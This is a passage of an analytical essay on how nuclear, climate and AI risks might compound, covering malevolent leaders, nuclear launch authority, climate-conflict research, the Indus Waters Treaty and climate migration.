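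Most of the danger that Ord attributes to great-power war is also included in his separate estimates for AI, engineered diseases and other weapons. Keeping the direct dangers separate, with one agreed category for each kind of disaster, avoids counting the same danger twice.

Separate study can also leave a risk uncounted. Nuclear specialists might omit the false alarm because it began with software, and AI specialists might omit it because missiles caused the deaths. Careful boundaries prevent double counting, but someone also has to check for gaps between the fields.

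### Different timetables

AI may transform the world before the worst climate stress arrives. In 2022 Halstead quoted two forecasts for very powerful AI, 2042 from Metaculus and 2040 from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and AI has advanced quickly since then. The extreme heat that Kemp and colleagues mapped would come around 2070. If by then AI has caused a catastrophe or given people far better ways to cope with heat and hunger, a forecast that combines today's politics with the climate of 2070 describes conditions that will never occur together.

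This argument supports studying climate change separately from nuclear weapons and AI, but not studying those two separately from each other. Governments already have nuclear arsenals and will still have them while companies build more powerful AI.

Its weakness is that climate stress begins before 2070. Haydn, a commenter in the 80,000 Hours discussion, argued that the danger comes from sudden shocks to the food supply rather than from average harvests. Writing during a severe heatwave in South Asia, he described a sequence in which heat and crop losses lead to migration, unrest, rising tension between India and Pakistan, and finally an accidental nuclear launch. The early steps could all happen this decade.

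Another participant observed that the rise in food prices between 2004 and 2011 was much larger than any effect of warming they had seen predicted. Political upheaval followed, but no war between nuclear powers. This is evidence that a price shock of that size doesn't usually cause such a war. It is very little help in estimating smaller chances, because a couple of episodes would probably pass without disaster whether the chance of catastrophe each time was one in a hundred or one in a million.

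The record on displacement is similar. Disasters drove 3.9 million people from their homes in India in 2020, and 829,000 in Pakistan, but Halstead notes that most people displaced by weather stay in their own country and soon return. Refugees did help bring about the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, but they had crossed the border to escape fighting between the Pakistani army and Bengali separatists.

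Whether climate change is already severe enough to compound the other dangers depends on what it is supposed to do. Today's climate shocks are mostly too small to break down a state, so the timetable argument is strong if the compounding claim depends on state collapse. But one bad harvest could be enough to tip a close election or make a frightened government less willing to back down, and a claim based on those effects fits easily into the next fifteen years. However, bad harvests and close elections also happen without global warming, so the smaller the shock needed, the less of the resulting danger can be attributed to climate change.

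## The case that leadership is the shared cause

Halstead looked for a causal link from warming to war and found a weak one. Other writers think this link matters less than who is in office. The same few leaders make the largest decisions about warheads, emissions and the rules for AI, so bad judgement by these leaders can raise all three risks at once, even if warming never causes a war.

A shared cause makes disasters coincide more often than separate estimates suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that one leader in five is reckless. A nuclear crisis and an AI disaster each have a 10% chance of happening during a reckless leader's term, and a 1% chance during anyone else's. Averaged over all leaders, each disaster has a 2.8% chance. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 0.08% of terms. The actual chance is

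$$0.2 \times (0.1 \times 0.1) + 0.8 \times (0.01 \times 0.01) = 0.00208,$$

or about 0.21%, more than two and a half times as high. Neither disaster affects the other in this example. They coincide more often only because both are likelier under the same leaders.

### Althaus and Baumann on malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some leaders are dangerous because of their personalities. They call people malevolent if they score very highly on at least some of four traits, which psychologists group together as the "Dark Tetrad":

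- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

The traits tend to go together, and mild versions are common. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with extreme cases, such as a politician who would kill former friends to secure power. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Malevolence this extreme produces reckless rather than desperate leadership, because the danger comes from the person. But not every reckless leader is malevolent, since someone can take terrible risks out of overconfidence or ideology without being cruel.

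They think malevolent people often reach power partly because they want it more than others do, and partly because deceit and ruthlessness help them get it. This advantage is greatest during revolutions and where the rule of law has broken down, because people who are reluctant to betray or murder their rivals tend to lose. Malevolent people can also be hard to recognise. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements.

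Once in office, such leaders could raise several risks together. Althaus and Baumann expect them to make threats more readily, compromise less and take more extreme gambles, which makes a dispute more likely to become a war. They also expect more corruption, censorship and distrust, which make it harder for a society to act together. This loss of cooperation is the main link to climate change, since no country can stop warming alone. A malevolent person in charge of a powerful AI project might ignore signs that the system was unsafe. If the system worked as intended, it could help a dictator rule permanently.

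EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, an overview of the subject, therefore treats malevolence as a risk factor and not as a separate danger.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to these risk factors "fairly weak". One reason for doubt is that historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Another is that political collapse can both bring a cruel person to power and cause atrocities in other ways. They also think extremist ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. But leaders who share an ideology can act very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused much less harm. That comparison suggests that a leader's personality matters, although the officials who had lived through Stalin's purges also had their own reasons to prevent another terror.

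### Keeping dangerous people out of office

The remedy Althaus and Baumann stress most is a test for malevolence that a clever candidate can't cheat. Candidates can easily lie in questionnaires and interviews. Former colleagues know more, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might eventually show whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain, though that would require much better neuroscience. Althaus and Baumann compare such a test to the vetting officials go through before seeing top-secret documents.

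No good test for malevolence exists, and even a good one would make many mistakes because extreme malevolence is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 50 harmless people along with the nine dangerous ones. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that tests can make errors, and warn that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths. A test would also do little to stop the most dangerous politicians, since a politician strong enough to ignore a constitution could ignore a test result. And power can corrupt people, so a candidate who passed might become dangerous later.

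Their political remedies are more familiar. They favour democracy, political stability and less polarisation. They also want more women in high office, because the traits are more common among men. They concede that many people already work on such reforms.

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial suggestion is that if parents or governments ever start choosing embryos for personality, they should avoid those with the highest genetic scores for malevolent traits. They don't recommend genetic enhancement, and they think it would be premature to campaign publicly for such selection. One of their worries is that a dictatorship might label independence "antisocial" and select against it.

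Few people have followed up on these ideas. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the problem as only "sometimes recommended" for people choosing a career and says its size relative to other problems is unclear.

### The 2026 Doomsday Clock statement

Since 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used a symbolic clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight representing catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 its Science and Security Board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board blamed a "failure of leadership" in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

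The board pointed to failures on each danger. Nuclear-armed states had not discussed arms control, recent United Nations climate summits had not emphasised phasing out fossil fuels, and the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI safety. The board also described a rise of nationalistic autocracy, which it said is "not in itself an existential threat" but a "threat accelerant", because it reduces accountability and makes the other dangers harder to reverse. It thought the leaders of the United States, Russia and China differed greatly in how autocratic they were, but all preferred competition to cooperation.

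The board sets the clock by judgement, not measurement, after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The clock moved forward four seconds in 2026, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported, but no formula turns seconds into a probability, so nobody can say how much extra danger that represents. The board's opinion deserves some weight because its members know these fields well. But they didn't compare the effect of leadership with that of other causes, and some of their examples fit a different explanation. Nearly every government takes part in the climate summits, so a few bad leaders can't easily account for decades of slow progress.

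### Who can order a nuclear launch

The case for focusing on individuals is strongest for nuclear weapons. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the rules for authorizing nuclear use in all nine nuclear-armed states. Governments keep many details secret, so parts of the comparison are uncertain.

| State | Who has the authority | Role of others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Defence secretary and top military adviser may give advice but have no veto |
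| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the order; their consent may be necessary |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials authenticate the order; custom favours consulting ministers |
| France | President | Senior military officers may take part |
| China | Central Military Commission, headed by the president | Decision may be collective |
| India | Political council led by the prime minister | Council is supposed to deliberate |
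| Pakistan | Committee of the National Command Authority | Committee is supposed to deliberate |
| Israel | Prime minister | Defence minister and military chief probably take part |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Senior officers might take part |

To launch a nuclear strike, an American president would choose from strike options that a military aide carries in a briefcase, then call the Pentagon's command centre. An officer would issue a challenge code, and the president would reply with a code from a card. The centre would then send the forces a coded message with the plan, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launching land-based missiles normally requires four officers in two underground capsules to turn their keys together.

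Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out, which always involves several people. The codes and keys prevent anyone from launching without the president's permission, but they don't test whether the president's decision is sensible. Officers might still resist an unexpected order. One American submarine captain said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a reason. But during a crisis, a bad order would look much more like a legitimate one.

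In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military chiefs to check any emergency order with him or the secretary of state. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, notes that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene. If the story is true, the country's protection against an unstable president depended on officers being willing to follow an improper instruction.

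Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* says a missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States. Analysts use part of that time to detect the launch and check the warning, which leaves the president a few minutes to decide how to respond before the missile lands. The president can also wait, because American forces could survive a first attack and still retaliate, though waiting would have terrible consequences if the warning is real. A president considering a first strike has no such deadline, and the law doesn't require approval from Congress. In a poll Dumbacher cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with one person having this power.

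No leader has comparable control over emissions, which depend on millions of firms and households. A president can weaken a climate policy, but a successor usually has years to restore it.

### Whether most leaders would act alike

Many political scientists doubt that personality matters much even in nuclear decisions. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the weapons make states "exceedingly cautious", whoever leads them. Leaders planning a conventional war must guess who will win, and they often guess wrong. Britain and France, for example, blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed opponent need to know only that they could lose their cities. Even a poor judge of military strength can understand that, so Waltz expected very different leaders to be similarly cautious.

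*Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) gives a counterexample from before the nuclear age. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat by Russia, Austria and France when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and immediately made peace. Prussia survived, although Elizabeth's death had not changed the size of any army.

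They also list aggressive rulers who repeatedly went to war, including Napoleon and Hitler, but admit that the list may be biased because equally aggressive rulers who never fought a war may be less well known. Their more useful claim is that individuals matter most when one person holds great power, when institutions are in conflict, or in times of great change. If that is right, a famine or financial collapse could make a leader's character more important even if it didn't change that character.

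The structural argument works best when the consequences of each choice are obvious. A writer for the politics site Good Authority suggests that leaders differ least in routine business and when, in the political scientist Robert Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire" and everyone runs for the door. They differ more when several responses seem reasonable. Presidents are likely to act alike when they know that an attack would bring certain retaliation. They have much more freedom to make a mistake when a radar warning is doubtful, or when they think a rival will back down after one more threat.

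Incentives also affect the three dangers differently. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear war, but voters' wish for cheap energy encourages emissions, and fear of falling behind encourages governments to hurry AI development. A kinder or calmer leader would face the same pressures. Althaus and Baumann accept that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate, not from malice. Replacing malevolent leaders might therefore do much more to reduce the risk of war than to reduce warming.

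A compromise is that large economic and geographical forces set the general course of events, while leaders affect its timing and form. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* applies this view to the growth of American power. The view may explain a century of history well enough, but it is less reassuring about nuclear war, where a single decision could cause irreversible harm.

### Cruel but cautious dictators

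Cruelty and willingness to risk annihilation are different traits. *Proliferation Has Moderating Effects*, in The American Conservative, quotes Waltz as saying that the Soviet Union and China behaved much more radically before they had nuclear weapons than afterwards. He also argued that rulers who seem mad still want a country to rule, and that Libya's Muammar Qaddafi, though supposedly irrational, often acted with caution. According to *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation and the Efficacy of Deterrence*, his critic Scott Sagan replied that rational behaviour by states is an assumption that researchers have not established by testing.

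The objection exposes a tension in Althaus and Baumann's account. They link psychopathy to extreme risk-taking, but they think the most dangerous malevolent people control their impulses well, because that helps them hide their intentions and gain power. Such a person might murder thousands of opponents at home, and perhaps gravely threaten humanity if he could use AI to rule forever, yet still avoid a nuclear war that would end his rule.

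Caution based on self-preservation can also disappear when a ruler expects to lose everything. As the Allies closed in on Berlin in 1945, Hitler wanted German schools, churches and hospitals destroyed. Waltz's argument depends on rulers wanting to stay in power, and Hitler no longer had a country to go on ruling.

### What this view predicts

If leadership is the shared cause, nuclear, climate and AI risks should tend to rise or fall together when a leader changes, even if arsenals, temperatures and technology stay the same. Neither the systems view nor the case for separate study predicts this. A death in office, like Elizabeth's, is a better test than an election, because the hardship that gets a new leader elected may also raise the risks directly.

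If leadership is the shared cause, the connection between hazards should look weaker when researchers compare similar leaders. A failed harvest should make little difference to a careful leader's chance of starting a war, and a reckless leader should be dangerous even when food is cheap. On the systems view, a failed harvest adds to the danger whoever is in charge. On the leadership view, a leader's influence should also be greatest where one person can act alone, so a change of president in Washington should affect nuclear risk more than a change of prime minister in a country whose council really deliberates.

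Leaders with mixed records are a problem for this view. The Bulletin's board condemned Donald Trump's climate and AI policies, but said his early efforts to halt the war in Ukraine and his suggestion of "denuclearization" had offered a glimmer of hope. Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that nuclear weapons must never be used. Such statements are a poor guide to what a president would do in a crisis. But if leaders who are reckless about one danger are often careful about another, bad leadership can't be a single cause of all three.

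## Does climate stress make war between nuclear-armed states more likely?

Halstead's low estimate of the risk from climate change depends on warming being weakly linked to war. Researchers have good evidence that unusual heat and drought make some kinds of violence more common, but nearly all of that violence happens within countries.

### How the weather reveals cause and effect

Hot countries tend to have more civil wars than cold ones, but they also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) gives the example of Norway and Nigeria, which differ in so many ways that nobody could tell how much of the gap in violence comes from temperature. The paper therefore compares each country only with itself. Politicians and rebels can't decide whether a year will be hot, so if Nigeria is consistently more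 violent in its hot years than in its cool ones, heat is probably a cause.

In symbols, the comparison is

$$\text{conflict}_{it} = \beta \times \text{climate}_{it} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The letter i stands for a place and t for a period, usually a year. The term μ is the place's usual level of conflict, which reflects its history, geography and institutions. The term θ covers anything that affected every place in the same period, such as the end of the Cold War, and ε is the unexplained variation. The researchers want to know β, the change in conflict when the weather departs from what is normal for that place.

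Hsiang and colleagues deliberately do not control for income, although poverty is one of the best predictors of civil war. Heat ruins crops and makes people poorer, so comparing hot and cool years at the same level of income would miss any violence that resulted from heat lowering incomes.

They measure weather in standard deviations, which are based on how much a place's weather normally varies. The temperature is within one standard deviation of the local average in about two years out of three.

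### How large the effect is

Hsiang and colleagues collected 60 studies of violence, on subjects ranging from drivers honking their horns in hot weather to the collapse of ancient empires. They reanalysed some of the data so that all the studies met the same standard. All 27 estimates of the effect of warmer conditions in modern times pointed towards more conflict. The same researchers repeated the exercise with 55 studies in *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015). Miguel presented a much larger update in a talk, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025).

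| Analysis | Rise in conflict between groups | Rise in violence between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| 2015 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | about 5% | about 2% |

Each figure is the increase when the temperature is one standard deviation above normal. Conflict between groups includes riots, fighting between communities and civil war. The comparison is approximate because the older figures are averages and the 2025 figures for conflict between groups are medians, but Burke and colleagues also estimate that the effects are roughly half as large as previously thought.

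These increases are relative, so a 5% rise would take a country's chance of civil war from 2% in a normal year to 2.1%. Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Simple multiplication then gives a rise in group conflict of 26% to 53% on the 2013 estimate, but 10% to 20% on the 2025 one. On the newer estimate, the country's chance of civil war would rise from 2% to at most 2.4%.

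One possible reason for the fall is publication bias, journals' preference for studies that find an effect. In 2013 Hsiang and colleagues argued that this bias was small. They had included unpublished papers, and many of the studies used weather only as a tool for investigating something else, so the researchers had little stake in the weather result. They also checked whether the statistical strength of the findings grew with sample size, as it should for a real effect, and saw no sign of strong bias. These are reasonable defences, but the estimate halved when the sample more than doubled, so the early studies probably overstated the effect. An effect remained, though, which would be surprising if publication bias had created all of it.

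### The El Niño study of 2026

In May 2026, Tyler Bagwell, Sylvia Dee and colleagues published the most detailed recent test of the link between climate and armed conflict. They used El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes the weather across much of the world, and its cooler counterpart, La Niña. Their data covered 555 armed conflicts between 1950 and 2023, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* describes how student researchers searched news reports in several languages to find where each conflict began.

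El Niño brings drought to some regions and rain to others. Bagwell and colleagues found a higher risk of conflict mainly in the regions that became drier, and no credible relationship in those that became wetter. This makes drought a much more convincing explanation, because an unrelated cause, such as a global recession, should have raised conflict in both.

They also found signs of a threshold in exposure to El Niño, beyond which stronger effects did not bring a proportionally higher risk of conflict. They linked both extreme phases of a similar cycle in the Indian Ocean to conflict, particularly in the Horn of Africa and parts of Southeast Asia.

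A threshold would make simple multiplication unreliable, because an extra degree of warming might change nothing in one place and push another over the limit. But the study covers natural cycles, so it isn't direct evidence of what a permanently warmer climate would do. Justin Mankin, a co-author, said in Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* that social, economic and political conditions matter far more than climate. He also warned that treating climate impacts as a security problem invites military responses to problems of development and government.

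### What a divided group of experts agreed on

The political scientist Halvard Buhaug and colleagues criticized the 2013 analysis for overstating the effect of climate. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, who wrote that analysis, replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014). Buhaug and Burke were later among 11 experts who tried to work out what they agreed on. Mach, Kraan and colleagues interviewed each expert for six to eight hours, then brought the group together for two days, and reported the results in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019).

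The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They ranked it near the bottom of a list of 16 causes. Poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence ranked highest.

On average, the experts also estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase at 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%, even though the experts had read the same research.

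The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objects that the study is unclear about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The 3% to 20% figure includes conflict linked to droughts that would have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions, so the share due to human-caused warming must be smaller, unless warming has also prevented some conflicts.

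Mach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied places where climate shocks led to violence more than places that stayed peaceful. Comparing each place with itself over time reduces the problem, because a country's usual level of violence no longer affects the result. But this method doesn't show that a peaceful country would react the same way. The 2025 update found that heat has a far smaller effect on armed conflict in the richer countries of sub-Saharan Africa than in the poorer ones. These studies are therefore more relevant to Pakistan than to the United States, Russia or China.

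### From a hot year to a hotter world

Most of the evidence concerns weather that lasts a season or a few years, while warming lasts for centuries. Farmers can't change crops halfway through a heatwave, but over thirty years they can plant something else, dig wells or move to a city. Estimates from single hot years might therefore exaggerate the effect of gradual warming.

Studies of past weather might also understate climate change's effect on conflict. A family can survive one bad harvest on its savings, but not five in a row. Burke and colleagues found that estimated effects tended to be larger in studies that covered longer periods and allowed more time for effects to appear. They infer that societies may not adapt automatically even over a decade or so. Mach and colleagues add that strong warming could cause damage with no historical precedent, in which case estimates based on past weather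 could be too high or too low.

Adaptation also depends on policy. After Mexico expanded its cash payments to poor families, hot weather had less effect on the murder rate. In Indonesia, poor rainfall triggered conflict except where farmers had good irrigation. A forecast for 2050 therefore has to include a guess about how much governments will spend to protect people from bad weather.

### Syria, link by link

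Syria suffered a severe drought from 2007 to 2010, and its civil war began in 2011. In 2015 the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that human-caused warming had made the drought worse. They said failed harvests then drove farming families into the cities, where overcrowding and strained public services added to the unrest. In 2017 Jan Selby, a specialist in the politics of water, and his colleagues disputed every step of this argument.

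Rainfall was very low, about 2.5 standard deviations below the historical average. Kelley and colleagues attributed 44% of the shortfall to human influence, while Selby and colleagues saw no clear and reliable evidence for any human contribution. Both accept that there was a drought but disagree about whether the region's long drying trend was natural.

They disagreed more about migration. Kelley and colleagues used an estimate that as many as 1.5 million people had moved because of the drought. Selby and colleagues thought 40,000 to 60,000 families was more realistic, or perhaps 300,000 people. The government had also cut fuel subsidies in 2008, which made pumping water much more expensive for farmers, so some of the families who left in those years would have struggled even with normal rain.

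The last link, from migration to war, is the hardest to test. Selby and colleagues found no solid evidence that the migrants had contributed to the start of the war. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, a review of the field, cites a later study that supports the migration explanation and describes researchers as still divided. Resolving the question would require evidence that protests started earlier or grew larger in neighbourhoods where many drought migrants had settled, and that the migrants or the pressure they caused were the reason.

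Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, ask how much the drought would matter if Kelley's account of its causes were right. They split the shortfall in rain into a natural part of 1.40 standard deviations and a human-caused part of 1.08. In earlier research they had found that each standard deviation of lasting drought raises the risk of conflict by about 3.54%. The human-caused part therefore adds

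$$1.08 \times 3.54\% \approx 3.8\%.$$

The estimated increase is about 3.6%, with a 90% range of 1.1% to 7.3% after allowing for uncertainty in both numbers. By that estimate, if Syria had a 10% chance of civil war without the drought, human-caused drying raised it by less than half a percentage point.

The calculation leaves out the unusual heat of those years, which might have had a larger effect than the lack of rain. It also assumes that drought has the same effect in Syria as in an average country, and it can't show whether migrants joined the protests. It still helps correct the rhetoric on both sides, because an effect can be real but too small to explain a war.

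### The missing wars

Mach and colleagues excluded wars between states from their study, and the other estimates are based overwhelmingly on riots, communal fighting and civil wars. *Water conflicts under climate change*, a review of research on disputes over fresh water, calls wars between countries uncommon. Koubi finds no robust evidence that climate change directly triggers conflict between groups through competition for scarce resources. But she cites one study in which climate-driven migration made the receiving country more likely to start a conflict with the country the migrants had left.

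Researchers who study weather and conflict have no cases of war between nuclear-armed states in which nuclear weapons were used. The United States used them against Japan in 1945, when no other state had them, and nobody has used them in war since. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a handful of times, so researchers also have very few examples of the events most likely to lead to nuclear war.

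A 5% rise in civil war doesn't imply a 5% rise in nuclear war. The usual explanation for the link between bad harvests and civil war is that a farmer with no crop has less to lose by joining the rebels, and this doesn't apply to a prime minister considering an air strike. He may face angry voters or a weakened economy, but those pressures could make him either more aggressive or more anxious to avoid the losses a war would bring.

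Disasters can also keep armies busy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Klare on the Pentagon's view of Climate Change* (2021), Klare, an American professor of peace and security studies, says US officers regard climate change as a distraction from preparing to fight China. After a typhoon hit the Philippines in 2013, for example, the United States sent dozens of warships and thousands of troops to help. Forces on a relief mission are less available for war, although a rival might see their absence as an opportunity.

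Klare is more worried about countries collapsing. He says the Pentagon fears that floods and water shortages could help break up the Pakistani state, after which militants might obtain its nuclear weapons. This danger fits the evidence on civil war better than a deliberate war between governments does, because it begins with violence inside a poor and divided country. But the state would also have to lose control of some of its most closely guarded possessions, and the studies of weather and conflict contain no example of that.

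### India, Pakistan and the Indus

Halstead thought a war between India and Pakistan was the one warming was most likely to contribute to. The two countries share rivers that depend partly on Himalayan ice, and American intelligence agencies consider both highly vulnerable to climate change (Brill 2023, *A New Argument for Nuclear Arms Control*). Klare predicted in 2021 that water scarcity would be the "tipping point" for local violence, and that this violence would lead to conflict between India, Pakistan and China.

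The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped negotiate, divided the six main rivers of the Indus system between India and Pakistan. India received the eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej), while Pakistan received most of the water of the western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), which carry roughly four-fifths of the total flow. India can use the western rivers to generate electricity, but the treaty limits how much of their water it may store. The two countries kept the treaty in force through their wars in 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999.

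In 2024, before the latest crisis, India formally asked to revise the treaty, citing changes in its population, its need for clean energy and attacks by militants from across the border. Climate policy was one of India's reasons for wanting more freedom to build hydroelectric dams. But the two governments had already disagreed about dams for years, and had pursued the dispute through letters, experts and a court.

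On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied. The next day India announced that it was suspending the Indus Waters Treaty until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two sides fought with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

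Terrorism set off the 2025 crisis, and the dispute over Kashmir explains much of the hostility behind it. India had attacked targets across the border after militants killed Indian troops in 2016 and 2019, and both times it left the Indus Waters Treaty in force, so it would probably have struck in 2025 even if there had been no treaty to suspend. Without the attack in Pahalgam, the dispute over dams would probably have remained a legal one.

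India suspended the treaty to put pressure on Pakistan, and no drought or shortage pushed it to do so. The fighting of May 2025 is so far poor evidence for Klare's prediction, but it does show that a government can use a river as a weapon during a crisis that began for other reasons.

India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty has probably made future water shortages more dangerous. India doesn't have enough reservoirs on the western rivers to hold back much of their summer flow, but it can change the timing of releases, which matters to farmers at sowing time. It has also stopped the regular exchange of river data. If the Chenab runs low in a dry spring, Pakistani officials may find it harder to tell whether the cause is the weather or an Indian dam. Their government has promised to treat a diversion as an act of war, so it would be under pressure to respond to what might be a natural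 drought.

A court of arbitration in The Hague ruled in June 2025 that it could still hear the dispute despite India's decision to suspend the treaty, but India rejects the court's authority. That same month, India's home minister, Amit Shah, said India would never restore the treaty, and the suspension was still in force at the end of 2025. The ceasefire stopped the fighting but did not settle the disputes over Kashmir and the rivers.

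The crisis fits Halstead's low estimate for this route fairly well. But he based that estimate partly on past cooperation over shared rivers, and the Indus treaty was one of the best examples.

### Melting ice in the Arctic

Climate change can also affect nuclear danger by melting Arctic sea ice. Russia keeps many of its nuclear-armed submarines on its Arctic coast, where the ice has helped to hide and protect them. As it retreats, foreign ships can operate closer to those waters for more of the year. Russian commanders who fear for the submarines may keep their forces on higher alert, which would leave less time to recognise a mistake.

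Gryazin and Marinova (2026), in *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic*, argue that warming is changing the physical conditions in which nuclear deterrence operates in the Arctic, while the institutions that could manage the danger are fragmented and "frozen in place". The Arctic Council, the region's main forum, had never dealt with military security, and seven of its eight members paused their work with the eighth, Russia, after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

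Koubi describes tension that arises from abundance rather than shortage, as melting ice exposes oil, gas and other resources that states may compete over. Brill, a former American ambassador, expects the competition for sea lanes and territory to be temporary. Nobody has measured how much any of this raises the chance of war. The melting is easier to establish than the supposed effect of harvests on leaders, but the danger it poses depends mainly on relations between Russia and NATO.

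### What would settle the question

Researchers could apply the El Niño method to pairs of nuclear-armed states. Wars are too rare, so they would have to count smaller events, such as border clashes, military alerts and nuclear threats. They would check whether the same two countries had more of these events when drought hit one or both. The study would need to include every pair, and peaceful years as well as famous crises.

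Even this would detect only a large effect. Suppose two rivals have a 20% chance of a serious confrontation in a normal year. If drought doubled that chance to 40%, researchers would need about 80 drought years and 80 normal years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If drought raised it by a tenth, to 22%, which is closer to the effects found for civil war, they would need roughly 6,500 of each. India and Pakistan have been openly nuclear rivals only since both tested weapons in 1998, so researchers have fewer than thirty years of evidence from them.

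Researchers will have to look for small effects in individual decisions. Cabinet papers and interviews could show whether leaders discussed harvests, food prices or river levels before ordering an attack, and whether they would have acted differently without those pressures. Proof that ministers chose a strike partly to distract the public from a food shortage would be strong evidence for the link in that case. Finding no sign of such concerns in the records of repeated crises would count against the link.

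Researchers could start testing now whether low water in the Indus leads to more hostility when the treaty is suspended. They have decades of river levels and official statements from when the treaty was working, and each dry season adds evidence from the suspension. If low water brings more threats and troop movements than it did before 2025, after allowing for militant attacks, then losing the treaty has made drought more dangerous. If threats still follow attacks regardless of river levels, terrorism and territory remain the better explanation for the hostility.

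## Do migration and insecurity bring hardline leaders to power?

Heat and drought have a modest effect on violence within countries, but they might still endanger the wider world by changing who governs. The usual argument is that failed harvests drive people across a border, voters on the other side resent them, and a hardliner wins the next election. A hardliner here means a politician who promises strict border control, harsh policing or fewer limits on the government's power. The argument holds only if climate stress moves people between countries and their arrival changes election results. Hardship at home might also help hardliners without any migration.

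### How many people would cross a border

Climate change could force up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Climate Change Could Force 216 Million People to Migrate* (2021), which announced the results of the Groundswell study. The figure assumes high emissions and unequal development, the most pessimistic of three scenarios, as the South China Morning Post's *Climate change could see 200 million people leave their homes* explained. The World Bank thought prompt action could reduce the number by as much as 80%, to about 43 million. The study omits migration between countries and doesn't analyse rich countries, according to Devex's *Climate change could internally displace 216M people, World Bank warns*.

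Groundswell therefore can't show how many people would reach Europe or the United States. It is more relevant to India and Pakistan, because South Asia is one of the regions it covers. But a Pakistani villager who moves to Karachi is a fellow citizen, and voters there may not react to her as they would to a foreign refugee.

In *Asylum Applications Respond to Temperature Fluctuations*, Missirian and Schlenker (2017) compared the weather in 103 countries with the number of their people who applied for asylum in the European Union between 2000 and 2014. Applications averaged 351,000 a year and rose when temperatures moved away from about 20°C. If everything else stayed the same, moderate emissions would add 98,000 applications a year by the end of the century (a 28% rise), and very high emissions would add 660,000 (188%). The lower figure is more useful because, as Ord pointed out, the world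 is not following the highest emissions scenario. An extra 98,000 applications a year is less than a tenth of the 1.26 million people whom Eurostat counted as seeking asylum in the EU in 2016.

A critic quoted in National Geographic objected that temperatures and civil conflict had both increased since 2000, independently of each other. Missirian and Schlenker replied that their method accounts for shocks that affect every country and, like the studies of weather and conflict, relies on random short-term changes in the weather.

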